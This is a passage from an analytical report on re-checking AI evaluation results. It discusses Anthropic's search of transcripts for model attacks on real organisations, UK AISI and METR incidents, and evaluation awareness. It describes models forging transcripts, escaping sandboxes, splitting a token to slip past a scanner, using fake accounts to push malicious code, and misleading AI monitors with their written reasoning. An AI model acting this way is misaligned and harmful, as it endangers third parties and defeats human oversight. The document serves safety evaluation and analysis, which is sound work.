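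Anthropic needed a cheap first stage because close reading is expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the attack on Hugging Face, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits on some 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. At that price, the second stage of Anthropic's search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, would have cost nearly $3 billion. METR's transcripts were extremely long, and the credits also paid for other analysis, but Claude's review was presumably still much less thorough.

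The first stage could miss a run that left no address in the transcript, such as one where the model ran a script that contacted an outside server and printed only "done". The second stage could miss a break-in that Claude mistook for part of the exercise. The search finds an incident only if both stages catch it, so their detection rates multiply. If the filter catches 95% of break-ins and Claude recognises 80% of those it reads, the search finds 76%.

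A more sensitive search also produces more false alarms. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in every 1,000, Anthropic's staff would have about 9,200 false alarms to check. They would have good reason to set a stricter threshold for flagging, at the risk of missing a real case.

Finding the four known incidents again was a small test of the search, like an inspector's trial on specimens with planted cracks. A search with a 47% chance of finding any given incident would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), so this result does not rule out a search that misses half of the incidents. Anthropic also designed the wider search knowing about all four, which made the test easier. A harder test would be to plant simulated break-ins of different kinds among the transcripts without telling the people running the search which ones they were.

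The first search found three of the four incidents now known, a detection rate of 75%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The 75% is also an upper estimate, because it excludes any incidents that both searches missed. The first search missed the January run because it had left out that transcript, as FirstEnergy's camera had left out the nozzles at the top of the Davis-Besse reactor, so reading the 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have helped.

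Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two surveys by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of animals counted in both. Applied to the two searches, this gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4 incidents, with none left to find, provided that the searches miss incidents independently. That assumption may not hold, because both searches relied on AI to read the transcripts and the people who designed the second knew what the first had found. Both could have missed a kind of break-in that Claude tends to overlook.

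Anthropic's conclusion also does not rule out less serious events. In a separate check of its recent internal evaluations, the company found several faults in its test environments that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in outside those environments.

### Why 3 in 141,006 is not a failure rate

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. Counting the six runs doubles the rate to about one in 23,500. Neither figure measures how likely a model is to attack a real company when it gets the opportunity.

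The 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have reached the internet, but in many of them it may have had a working target and no reason to look elsewhere. The incidents tended to follow when a model could not finish the exercise as intended. If, for example, only 60 of the runs combined an open connection with a target the model could not reach or break into, six break-ins would be a rate of one in ten such runs. Anthropic has not published the number of such runs, so the true rate could be very different.

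Four of the six break-ins came from the same exercise, and in all four the model mistook the same real company for its target, so the six are not independent events. If Irregular had chosen a more distinctive name for its fictional company, there might have been two break-ins instead of six.

Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use either, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. To estimate a real-world rate, Anthropic would need to know how often a model in use faces an impossible task with unclear limits, and Anthropic says it doesn't know this.

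### From an operational failure to a fault in the models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model through a test). It based this judgment mainly on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 and the research model had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic therefore concluded that they had attacked real systems by mistake.

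By 31 August, Anthropic had added two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, it confirmed both, calling them biased reasoning and recklessness. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

The July diagnosis had some merit. The prompts gave the models false information and did not say which systems were off limits. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up its exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented it. Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened in a properly sealed environment. Sealing the environment would have prevented the harm, but the models would have reasoned just as badly and probably nobody would have found out.

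Anthropic published within a week, and says its wish to disclose quickly limited the analysis. Publishing quickly was probably right for the affected organisations and for other developers who might have the same problem, but the company could have published the facts in July and held back its conclusion about the cause.

### What re-running the scenarios added

A transcript records only one sequence of events. To find out what would have happened if something had been different, Anthropic cut each transcript off at a chosen step, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times.

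Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems at about 1% of its steps. It could therefore recognise the signs, but something about the task affected how it read them.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
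|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Said they might be real in 88% of re-runs instead of about 11%, but left the test environment about as often (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Internal research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
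| Internal research model | Real company's name replaced by an invented one | Never stopped |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that began by accepting that the target was real | Always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Business record showing that the company was real | Acted against it in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted against it in 23%, mostly by reading data |
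| Opus 4.7 | Explicit prohibition in its instructions | Never acted against it |

The results for Mythos 5 undermine the July explanation. If the model had attacked real systems only because it took them for simulated ones, stronger evidence that they were real should have reduced the attacks. That evidence changed what the model wrote but hardly affected its attacks. Opus 4.7, by contrast, already recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, so a clear statement of what was off limits worked much better than more evidence that the company was real.

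Re-running the research model overturned the most encouraging finding from July. The model had stopped on its own after recognising a real company, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. When Anthropic re-ran the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of stopping stayed at 5.5% for every further ten actions, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But if whatever kept it going through one set of ten actions also kept it going through the next, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

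These experiments are limited because each began partway through an attack, and some of the harmful behaviour may just have been the model continuing what it had started. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AI models also simulated many of the responses and graded the results. Comparisons between versions of the same scenario are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

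Anthropic also tried tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the translation suggested that they were real. These tools can produce false text, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model privately doubted what it wrote.

Anthropic also reviewed an older set of test results. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which included exercises that taught the model to respect limits. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic discounted the difference because it was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

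### When the transcript is incomplete or false

Some of the records in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack were false. OpenAI's agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks legitimately, and they worked out how to make a transcript display one command while a different one ran. METR found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, at least 96 of them. The cases it found were small tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". The true share is probably higher than 7%, because METR's automated search missed several cases that its staff knew about, and a skilful forgery would be harder to spot than a test.

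Agents also tried to trigger resets that would have erased recent activity from their transcripts. METR saw no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July, the end of the period it examined, though a successful erasure would have removed some of the evidence.

Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. The transcripts give no reason to doubt this, but they are weak evidence about concealment. Records of network traffic, kept where the model cannot change them, would provide an independent check and would also show connections that left no address in the transcript.

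Incomplete records can mislead investigators even when nobody has tampered with them. METR first spent two days at OpenAI with part of the data, and OpenAI later invited it back twice to see more. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' joint project, was the name of an agent. By the end, they had records of the vast majority of the relevant activity, but not all of it.

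### When an AI model does the reading

With hundreds of millions of transcripts, developers have little choice but to use AI models to read most of them. The evaluated model's written reasoning can also mislead the model reading the transcript. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation and concluded that no harm was being done. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the system flagged about 50%.

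Removing the reasoning does not always help. The same system flagged the internal research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm. Anyone searching old transcripts should have the reader judge each one twice, with and without the reasoning, and follow up a flag from either reading. This would roughly double the cost. Anthropic does not say whether Claude saw the reasoning during the search of 9.2 million transcripts.

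METR had similar trouble when it relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts. Sol was one of the models OpenAI had been running in the experiments that led to the attack. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second AI reader reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning it was. METR found no evidence that either reader had played down the behavior on purpose. A reader that reasons like the model under investigation could make the same excuses for it without intending to deceive. Readers from another company would be less likely to do so, but giving them access to confidential transcripts would be difficult.

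METR also could not re-run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. METR therefore could not test the agents' stated reasons as Anthropic had tested Claude's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

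METR's agreement on the Claude incidents gives it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks and could be extended. METR also published a report about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but that report concerns the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

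### Delays and the keeping of records

Anthropic disclosed the January incident about eight months after it happened, and the earliest of the other three after more than three months. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack eight days after it ended. The difference may be mainly because Hugging Face detected the intruders and cut off their access, whereas Anthropic had to find its incidents in its own files.

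A search of old transcripts helps outsiders only if the developer publishes what it finds, and OpenAI was slower to disclose other cases. It later described at a security conference how its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI also did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters made it public.

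Such a search also depends on the developer having kept the transcripts. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to keep their documentation for ten years, which is long enough for a search like Anthropic's, provided the documentation is detailed enough. If Anthropic had kept only a description of each exercise and the model's score, it could not have found any of the four incidents, because a score does not show whose computers the model attacked.

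To repeat Anthropic's experiments, investigators would also need the model. A developer may sensibly restrict access to a dangerous model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. If the developer keeps a secured copy for as long as it keeps the transcripts, investigators can still test whether the model's stated reasons explain what it did.

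## Testing AI models again after a new failure is found

A search of old transcripts can find only failures that happened while someone was keeping a record. To learn whether a model or its successor will repeat a failure, developers need a re-test designed around that failure. OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government laboratory ran such re-tests in the summer and autumn of 2026, and the better scores were hard to interpret.

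### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) concerns a general-purpose model that the company built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its test environment blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite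 it.

Earlier models gave up when they met such a restriction. A ten-minute test cannot show what a model does after an hour, and repeating it may not help. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at every action, a test of 20 actions would reveal the fault 2% of the time, and a run of 2,000 actions would reveal it 86% of the time. A hundred short tests would do as well as the long run because they contain the same number of actions. But OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long runs. If a fault never appears in the first 20 actions, no number of 20-action tests will detect it.

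Many of OpenAI's controls checked actions one at a time. In one case, each of the model's steps could look acceptable on its own, even though the sequence bypassed a security control. An evaluation that grades single replies has the same weakness.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations meant to match real use in length and content. It trained the model to keep following its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that tracks a whole run and can pause it and alert the user. Finally, it gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

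Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that every action they missed was of low severity, but it gives no rates. The missing figures matter because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a replayed model may not repeat its original behaviour, since its choices are partly random and engineers cannot rebuild the environment perfectly. If the model misbehaved in 50 original runs but in only 20 of the replays, and the safeguards caught 18 of those, their detection rate would be 18 out of 20. The other 30 replays would provide no evidence about that rate.

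The "low-severity" label is also open to question, since at least two of the missed actions look minor partly because they failed. One was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out. In the other, the model tried to get into other employees' computing resources for no good reason.

OpenAI also says it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. It disclosed the Hugging Face attack the next day. That attack began in a test environment, so the statement about internal use may still be true, but it is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. All this was a reasonable basis for restoring limited access, since the company could pause the model again, but it would be weak evidence for a public release.

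### The UK AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had its own incident that July. On the 28th, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute ended all the runs within an hour. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute had run a capture-the-flag exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

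| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a stranger's public project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

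Anthropic's earlier incidents happened because someone left an internet connection open by mistake. UK AISI had opened its connection on purpose, so that models could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, so it was relying on an old risk assessment for much more capable systems.

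Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36%. But they weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The instructions also varied, and some wrongly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attempted the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. In other runs, a model went outside the exercise even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. The 21% is therefore an average over several different situations and would poorly predict the rate in any one of them.

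### The October re-tests

Anthropic and UK AISI published separate investigations on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic also re-ran models from partway through a transcript, as it had for its own incidents. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

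The 83% is presumably so much higher than the original 21% because every replay started partway through a run that had ended in an attack. Starting partway through also weakens the comparison between models, because the other models took over a situation that Mythos 5 had created, which they might never have reached on their own or might have reached by a different route.

In September, the company had also given newer models its simulated exercise with no permitted solution. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

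UK AISI took another approach, described in The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

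*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who relied on questions alone would have passed the model. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

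### Better training or a recognised test?

Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised an evaluation. Both could be partly right, and the practical question is how a newer model would behave if it did not suspect a test.

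The score alone cannot answer this. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, f its rate of harmful behaviour when it does not, and g its rate when it does. The measured rate is:

$$\text{measured rate}=(1-a)f+ag$$

Suppose an older model never recognises the test and attacks in 80% of runs, while a newer one attacks in 30%. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Recognises the test | Attacks when it does not | Attacks when it does | Measured rate |
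|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reduced attacks | 0% | 30% | (never happens) | 30% |
| The model is careful only in tests | 71% | 80% | 10% | 30% |

In the second row, the newer model is as dangerous as the old one whenever it fails to recognise a test.

Anthropic has some direct evidence for the first explanation. It built a new test of biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and kept it out of training. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of any production model. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, the model's rate of biased reasoning fell. This is better evidence than a comparison between two finished models, which differ in many ways. But the test measures how models reason, and a model could recognise it as a test. Anthropic claims only that the result may explain some of the improvement.

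Recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's score. The model may attack because it thinks the targets are fake and nobody will get hurt, or hold back because it thinks somebody is grading its restraint. In the September exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Some of those runs might have ended harmlessly if the models had thought the targets were real.

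Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse in July while dealing with real people. Evaluators have no similar reason to take a model's good behaviour at face value when it has noticed the test.

Nobody can settle the disagreement by repeating the July runs with newer models, since that would expose strangers to attack. UK AISI also no longer gives models open internet access by default. This makes its tests safer, but a closed environment may also be easier to recognise as a test.

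### What evaluation awareness does to earlier results

Evaluation awareness affects earlier tests as well as re-tests. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that recognises a test may underperform if the test measures dangerous skills, or behave better than it would in real use if the test measures its conduct. If developers discover that a model recognises their tests, they have to reconsider every clean result it has already produced.

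Take a test that would detect some harmful tendency in 80% of cases if the model suspected nothing, and suppose that the model always behaves well once it recognises the test. Only the unrecognised share of the tests can then reveal the fault. If the chance of a fault was 10% beforehand, a clean result means the following:

| Share of tests recognised | Effective probability of detection | Chance of the fault after a clean result |
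|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 2.2% |
| 13% | 70% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 8% | 9.3% |

Evidence that a model recognises tests is an undercutting defeater for its old scores. The scores may be accurate records of what the model did, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do. Adding more tests of the same style helps less than it seems to, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

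The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the rate was about 13% for that model, which Anthropic released in 2025, and much lower for earlier models. Developers can make the same count for old evaluations if they kept the transcripts. But the count is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

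Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found patterns associated with fake or suspicious content that grew stronger over the course of training. When researchers suppressed such patterns, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained only part of the model's improvement over its predecessors. Similar experiments could help settle the argument about Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although suppressing a pattern may also change other things about the model.

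A third method is to give a model records from tests and from real work and see whether it can tell them apart. UK AISI did this with records of its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. O'Brien reports that leading models can already tell the two apart very reliably. This is closer to an upper limit on how often models recognise tests while working, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not be thinking about it during a task.

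These measures leave a wide range for the remaining chance of a fault. In the example above, that chance is between 3.3% and 9.3% for a model that mentions 13% of its tests but could identify 90% of them.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report

METR faced this uncertainty when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It disagreed with the report mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. As with Opus 4, METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. Apollo Research, which also tests models for developers, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

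METR had another reason for doubt, which did not depend on guessing what the model had noticed. The assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, and METR suspected that it had missed more. Known misses show that the detection rate was below 100% for at least some faults, but working out how far below requires knowing how many faults there were in total.

METR reasonably relied on the model's uneventful weeks of public use, since public use consists mostly of real tasks, where a model's awareness of tests should distort the results much less. But ordinary users rarely give a model a cyberattack exercise with the safeguards switched off, so such a record is weak evidence of how it would behave in one.

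The system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5 rates the model's behaviour in pre-release tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later acknowledged that its auditing had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the incidents. It found that its tests had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's scope. A model could therefore have passed all the earlier tests without noticing that they were tests, so evaluation awareness may not be needed to explain why the auditing missed the problem.

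### When developers train on the test

Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its pre-release tests. Developers will also want to train their models to behave well in similar situations, but that training changes what passing the test means.

Training on a test may correct the fault, but it may also teach the model the right answer to that particular test, which lowers the test's probability of detection. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model still has the fault in unfamiliar situations. A pass on a fresh test with a detection rate of 0.8 would reduce this to 2.2%. If training has made even a faulty model pass 95% of the time, a pass reduces it only to about 9.5%, so other evidence is needed to show any real improvement from the training.

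Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on "contamination or 'Goodharting'". Goodharting refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it. Contamination can also happen by accident. Anthropic published the transcript of one of the Mythos 5 incidents so that other researchers could study it, but later models may read it during training unless developers filter it out.

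OpenAI reports that when its models improved on evaluations derived from real incidents, they also behaved more safely in use. A substantial improvement in use would be good evidence that the training did more than teach the models the answers to the evaluations. But OpenAI has not published figures for either improvement, so outsiders can't judge how much carried over.

### Held-out variants

One remedy is to write several versions of a test and keep some out of training. Suppose a team writes 20 versions of an impossible exercise and trains the model on 15 of them. Before training, the model failed 40% of the time on every version. After training, it fails 2% of the time on the 15 practised versions and 25% on the other five. The failure rate fell by 38 points on the practised versions, but only 15 points of that improvement carried over to the new ones.

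The held-out versions need to differ from the others in more than names and details. If the same people write all 20 in the same style, a model may learn to recognize their exercises and behave well only in those. This training might even increase evaluation awareness by giving the model more examples of tests.

Held-out tests also become less reliable when developers use them to choose between models. If a developer runs 100 held-out tests on each of 20 trial versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 5%, there is a better-than-even chance that the best-scoring version will fail at most once. A developer who reports that score will claim a failure rate of 1% or less, even though the version is no safer than the other 19. The developer needs to test the chosen version again with material that wasn't used to choose it.

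### Realistic replay and its limits

Another remedy is to make tests more like real work. UK AISI built on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, to simulate a coding assistant working inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often in this simulation than in Petri itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues used the institute's methods to check whether four leading models would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). This result deserves more weight than a clean result from an obviously artificial test, but only as evidence about sabotage in that kind of job.

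Replaying a real incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, gives the tested model a history that nobody had to invent. After the restart, however, engineers or another AI model have to simulate the outside world's responses, and the tested model may notice the change. A replay also covers only situations that some model has already been in, so it can help show whether a developer has fixed a known failure but is unlikely to reveal new ones.

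OpenAI relies on limited use under close monitoring, where the tasks are real and there is no test for the model to detect. But a small trial can easily miss a rare failure. If a model fails seriously once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that the failure won't occur in a trial of 1,000 tasks. The company would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of the failure occurring at least once, and its monitor would have to detect it.

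## Where the comparison between hardware, software and AI models holds

In the table, "old check" means whatever somebody had already done when the defect came to light.

| Case | Old check | New defect | Could the old check have shown it? | System and conditions unchanged? | Use made of the old check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney fan blades | Thermal acoustic scans | Fatigue cracks that began inside the blade | Yes, but inspectors dismissed the signals | No, cracks grew between scans | FAA credited many scans in 2019 and refused old ones in 2021; maker re-read 9,606 records | A blade that passed the re-reading broke over Denver |
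| Davis-Besse | Camera inspections of the reactor head | Cracks around nozzles, then a corrosion cavity | Not at nozzles the camera missed, and doubtful under old deposits | No, cracking and corrosion continued | NRC accepted a delay to February 2002 | Workers found the cavity in March 2002 |
| French reactors | Ultrasound for thermal fatigue | Stress corrosion cracks | Sometimes | No, ten years could pass between inspections | EDF re-read written reports to choose where to look first | Some suspicions right, some wrong, at least one cracked reactor missed |
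| Ariane 5 | Equipment tests and Ariane 4 flights | Number too large for its format | No, the old trajectory never produced it | Software nearly the same, trajectory new | Project treated the unit as qualified | Rocket lost |
| Infineon chips | About 80 security evaluations | Timing leak in signatures | Probably, with a stricter rule on timing | Code the same, attackers better | Makers built certified products on certified chips | Roche extracted keys in 2024 |
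| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage risk assessment | Training pressure on written reasoning | Only after METR asked about it | Models similar, some details redacted | METR accepted the result for Opus 4.1 | Anthropic revised its report |
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Test runs with stored transcripts | Attacks on real organisations | Yes in the transcripts, no in the scores | Transcripts the same, newer models in use | Anthropic re-read transcripts and re-ran models | Four incidents found, first explanation withdrawn |
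| OpenAI's long-running model | Pre-deployment evaluations | Getting round controls during long tasks | No | No, model and length of task both new | OpenAI added new evaluations | Limited access restored |
| UK AISI's cyber exercise | Risk judgement made for earlier models | Attacks on real people | No | No, models more capable | UK AISI kept internet access open | Unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs |

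In several of these cases the earlier check had detected something, but somebody explained it away or nobody looked at it. Anthropic now thinks it had also seen milder forms of its models' misbehaviour. Its published reports on earlier tests describe Claude Fable 5 justifying price-fixing in a business exercise after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searching a computer for users' credentials. Neither resembled an attack on a real company closely enough to prompt a search. Similarly, the small warm spot in the 2010 scan of the United 1175 blade seemed much more significant once people knew what happened later.

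### Defects that grow and defects that do not

A clean scan of a blade loses value as evidence with every flight, because cracks start and grow. A programming error is present from the first copy, so a clean software test keeps its original value until someone changes the program or how it is used.

A crack also becomes easier to find as it grows, which is why shorter inspection intervals made sense for the fan blades. A programming error does not become easier to find over time, so software owners need different tests rather than more frequent ones.

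Hardware and software differ less than this contrast suggests. The layout of EDF's pipes and the repairs to the Penly 1 weld dated from construction, and engineers could search old files for both, much as a programmer might search old code. The flaw in the Infineon chips did not change, but it became more dangerous because people learned how to exploit it.

A released AI model is closer to software. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they stay fixed until the developer changes them. But its behaviour can get worse during a single task, as OpenAI found when its models lost track of instructions in long runs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The developer's equivalent of an inspection interval is therefore the length of the test, which has to be comparable to the length of the job.

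### One check for every copy

Each fan blade has its own history, so a scan of one blade provides little evidence about a particular crack in another, and most blades of a suspect design are still sound even after one has failed. Copies of a program are identical, so a test of one copy can apply to all of them. A failure in one copy can also occur in the others, as it did when Ariane 5's primary and backup guidance units, which ran the same software, both failed from the same error.

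AI models fit this comparison only partly. All copies of a model have the same weights, but its output is partly random, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently. UK AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in its July exercise, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of them came from Mythos 5. The same weights also produced 34 runs with no such action, so a single clean run is weak evidence about the next one.

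Enough clean runs can still be good evidence about every copy of a model. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs of a certain kind, 59 independent runs of that kind have a 95% chance of showing the misbehavior at least once. An inspector who finds a cracked blade can make the fleet safer by taking it out of service, but a developer cannot remove a bad copy of a model, because every copy is the same. The Mythos 5 that attacked strangers, for example, was the same model as the one that did not.

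Copies in use also differ in the filters around them. Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations without the filters it ships with released models. It later found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three main incidents, and that those in its automatic coding mode would have blocked two of them. Testing a model without filters can therefore overstate the danger of the released product, but testing only the filtered product shows little about what happens if the filters fail.

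### Small changes

If a pipe holds at 100 bar and at 120, engineers can reasonably expect it to hold at 110. Metal usually responds smoothly to small changes, so a few tests can cover a range of loads or crack sizes. The unexpectedly deep crack in the repaired weld at Penly 1 was one exception.

In software, the exceptions are common. Ariane's program could convert 32,767 correctly and fail at 32,768. Passing tests on either side of a value does not show that the program handles that value. Engineers can partly make up for this by reading the code, where anyone who thinks to look for the limit of a 16-bit number can easily see it.

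An AI model has no such line for them to read. One of the test models described below gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor who never mentioned an employer could question it for a week and not see this behavior. Average scores over many tasks often change gradually from one model to the next, so DeepMind's buffer below its danger threshold is not unreasonable. But behavior on particular inputs can change abruptly even when the average changes smoothly, and a newly identified defect may well be one of those abrupt changes.

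### The cost of looking again

EDF had to shut down reactors and cut out pipes to find out whether echoes recorded in earlier inspections came from cracks, so it had good reason to learn what it could from the old reports first. A stored AI model can be tested any number of times without damage. Fifty-nine runs of 34 hours each would take about 2,000 hours one after another, but a developer with enough computers could run them all at once and have the transcripts in a day and a half. A developer who relies on old results when the model is still available therefore needs a stronger reason than EDF had.

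Some reasons for not rerunning an earlier evaluation are fair. The developer may have deleted the old model, and replaying an attack against real systems would be reckless. Reading the results may also take more work than producing them.

For software and AI models, thinking of a test is often harder than running it, so even an easy test may not be run. Nobody tried Ariane 5's trajectory on the inertial unit's software until after the accident, and Anthropic had never run a cyber exercise with no permitted solution before its incidents.

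### Objects that react to the check

Unlike a weld, which stays the same during an inspection, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Its behaviour can also depend on the particular check. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, the model was more likely to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

OpenAI describes a plainer case, in which a scanner blocked its long-running model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The scanner had detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running, so that the whole string never appeared in one place. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A trial of the scanner on ordinary tokens might have given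 a detection rate near 100%, but that rate would not have predicted whether the scanner would catch the model's second attempt.

A crack in hardware does not become harder to detect once an inspector has found it, but a defect in an AI model may. The nearest precedent is the security chip, where attackers adapt to each new defence. However, the threat there comes from the attackers, and evaluators do not expect the chip itself to change its behaviour during testing, as an AI model might.

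### How engineers measure detection with planted flaws

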